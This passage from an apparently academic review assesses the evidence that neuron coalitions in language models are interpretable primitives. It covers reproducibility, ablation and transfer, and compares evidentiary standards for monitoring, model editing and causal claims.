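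The researcher should also search for a smaller group on one set of queries and compare the best subset with the full group on another. A group of 24 neurons has about 17 million subsets, so the researcher will test only some of them, and the best one found will look better on the queries used to find it than it really is.

### Where the published coalitions stand

The results of Chowdhury and colleagues support some claims about coalitions on average. No individual coalition has yet gone through the whole sequence.

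| Evidence | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Scores averaged over three seeds, but no comparison of members | Unreported |
| Prediction | The best-matching statistic, chosen and scored on the same TREC pairs | Missed |
| Rivals | Large advantages over random groups and clusters, but no runner-up names | Partly met |
| Intervention | Large drops after ablation, but no test that changes only the concept | Partly met |
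| Boundaries | No tests of subsets, single neurons or alternative groups | Unreported |
| Transfer | Three models and three tasks, with a separate search for each | Unreported for any one coalition |

Chowdhury and colleagues describe their coalitions as "reproducible", and the scores are steady. For Pythia on the covered query term ratio, for example, the match with the best statistic was 0.63 ± 0.01. They do not specify whether the seeds changed the fine-tuning, the sampling or both. Average scores can also be steady when the partitions share no coalition. Suppose four neurons have a pair score of 0.13 for A–B, C–D, A–C and B–D. One run could output {A,B} and {C,D}, and another {A,C} and {B,D}, and the average would be 0.13 both times.

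The sampling makes this a real possibility. If the algorithm drew candidate groups uniformly, a pair linked in one run would have about a 14 percent chance of appearing in the first batch of another. A sampler that favours high-scoring groups, like the one in the appendix, should draw the same groups more often. Chowdhury and colleagues have published their coalition files and scripts, so other researchers could rerun the search and measure the overlap without fine-tuning anything.

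The alignment scores are squared correlations, which pass the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues when the inputs are not selected for high activation. This counts in favour of the language-model results. Digit purity in the MNIST experiment is weaker evidence, because it uses only the 128 images that activate a coalition most and ignores all other images of the same digit.

Barez and colleagues score necessity as the fraction of performance lost after ablation. For the relevance models, the drop in NDCG@10 after ablating one coalition gives a necessity of roughly 0.19 to 0.23, though, as before, it is unclear which coalitions Chowdhury and colleagues ablated. The published averages also leave out attribution faithfulness. The method with the highest interaction scores also had the largest drops, but this compares methods, so it remains unknown whether removing the highest-scoring coalitions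 within a layer does the most damage.

### A weaker standard for monitoring and editing

Many uses of a named group don't require it to be a primitive. Suppose a search company wants to detect web pages that repeat popular search words to climb the rankings. A coalition whose activity reliably picks out such pages is useful even if ten other coalitions do the same, or if its neurons represent several concepts. The company only needs to know how often the coalition misclassifies the kind of pages it will be used on.

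Editing a model needs different evidence. A company that wants its ranking model to rely less on exact word matches could weaken the coalition and check that paraphrased passages move up while other rankings stay the same. It would need the intervention evidence and a specificity test, but it would not matter much whether a smaller group of neurons could have the same effect.

Leask and colleagues similarly think that autoencoder features may be useful tools even if they are not the basic units of a network. They suggest choosing the size of the autoencoder to suit the task. Yavuz likewise considers neuron groups useful handles on a model's behaviour. Another argument for the weaker standard is that few labels would reach practical use if each needed all six kinds of evidence.

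But a weak label can fail once conditions change. If the coalition responds to the number of matches and not to the share of words found, the alarm will miss pages that include every popular word once, and people who learn how the alarm works will write such pages. For monitoring, skipping the boundaries test is therefore reasonable, but skipping transfer is risky. The label should also describe its use, as in "detects repeated search words on web pages", so that nobody later cites it to explain how the model ranks passages.

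### A stricter standard for causal claims

Even with all six kinds of evidence, calling a coalition an interpretable primitive would depend on assumptions that the tests don't check. *Position* argues that a paper making a causal claim should say so in its abstract, list the identification assumptions behind the claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. Its audit of the field found that researchers repeatedly support causal claims with good scores, such as those for faithfulness or completeness, without stating these assumptions.

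In 2024, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a chosen direction can change a model's behaviour even when the behaviour does not normally depend on that direction. A researcher who patched only the part of a coalition's activity that lies along a concept vector could produce the same effect. Copying the whole group's activations from another input avoids choosing a direction, but the resulting mixture of old and new activations may be one that the model never produces itself.

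For the query-word coalition, the main assumptions would be that the written passages differ only in the share of words found, that the last token is the right place to patch, and that the patched activations resemble ordinary ones. The first is the easiest to test. A second writer could write new passages from the same instructions, and a large change in the results would suggest that the writing itself affects them.

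A stricter test would require uniqueness for the network's whole vocabulary, as in the theory of Peng and colleagues. A coalition would then be atomic only if the most economical complete description of the network includes it. This would guard against a name that works well but doesn't match how the network divides its work, like "sidewalktree". It would also make every primitive depend on an explanation of the rest of the network, which nobody has for a large language model. Recurrence on different data is a more practical test. Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on five different text collections shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, depending on the pair, while principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions, usually found none in common. A researcher could run the coalition search on legal, medical and web passages and count how many named groups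 appear in all three.
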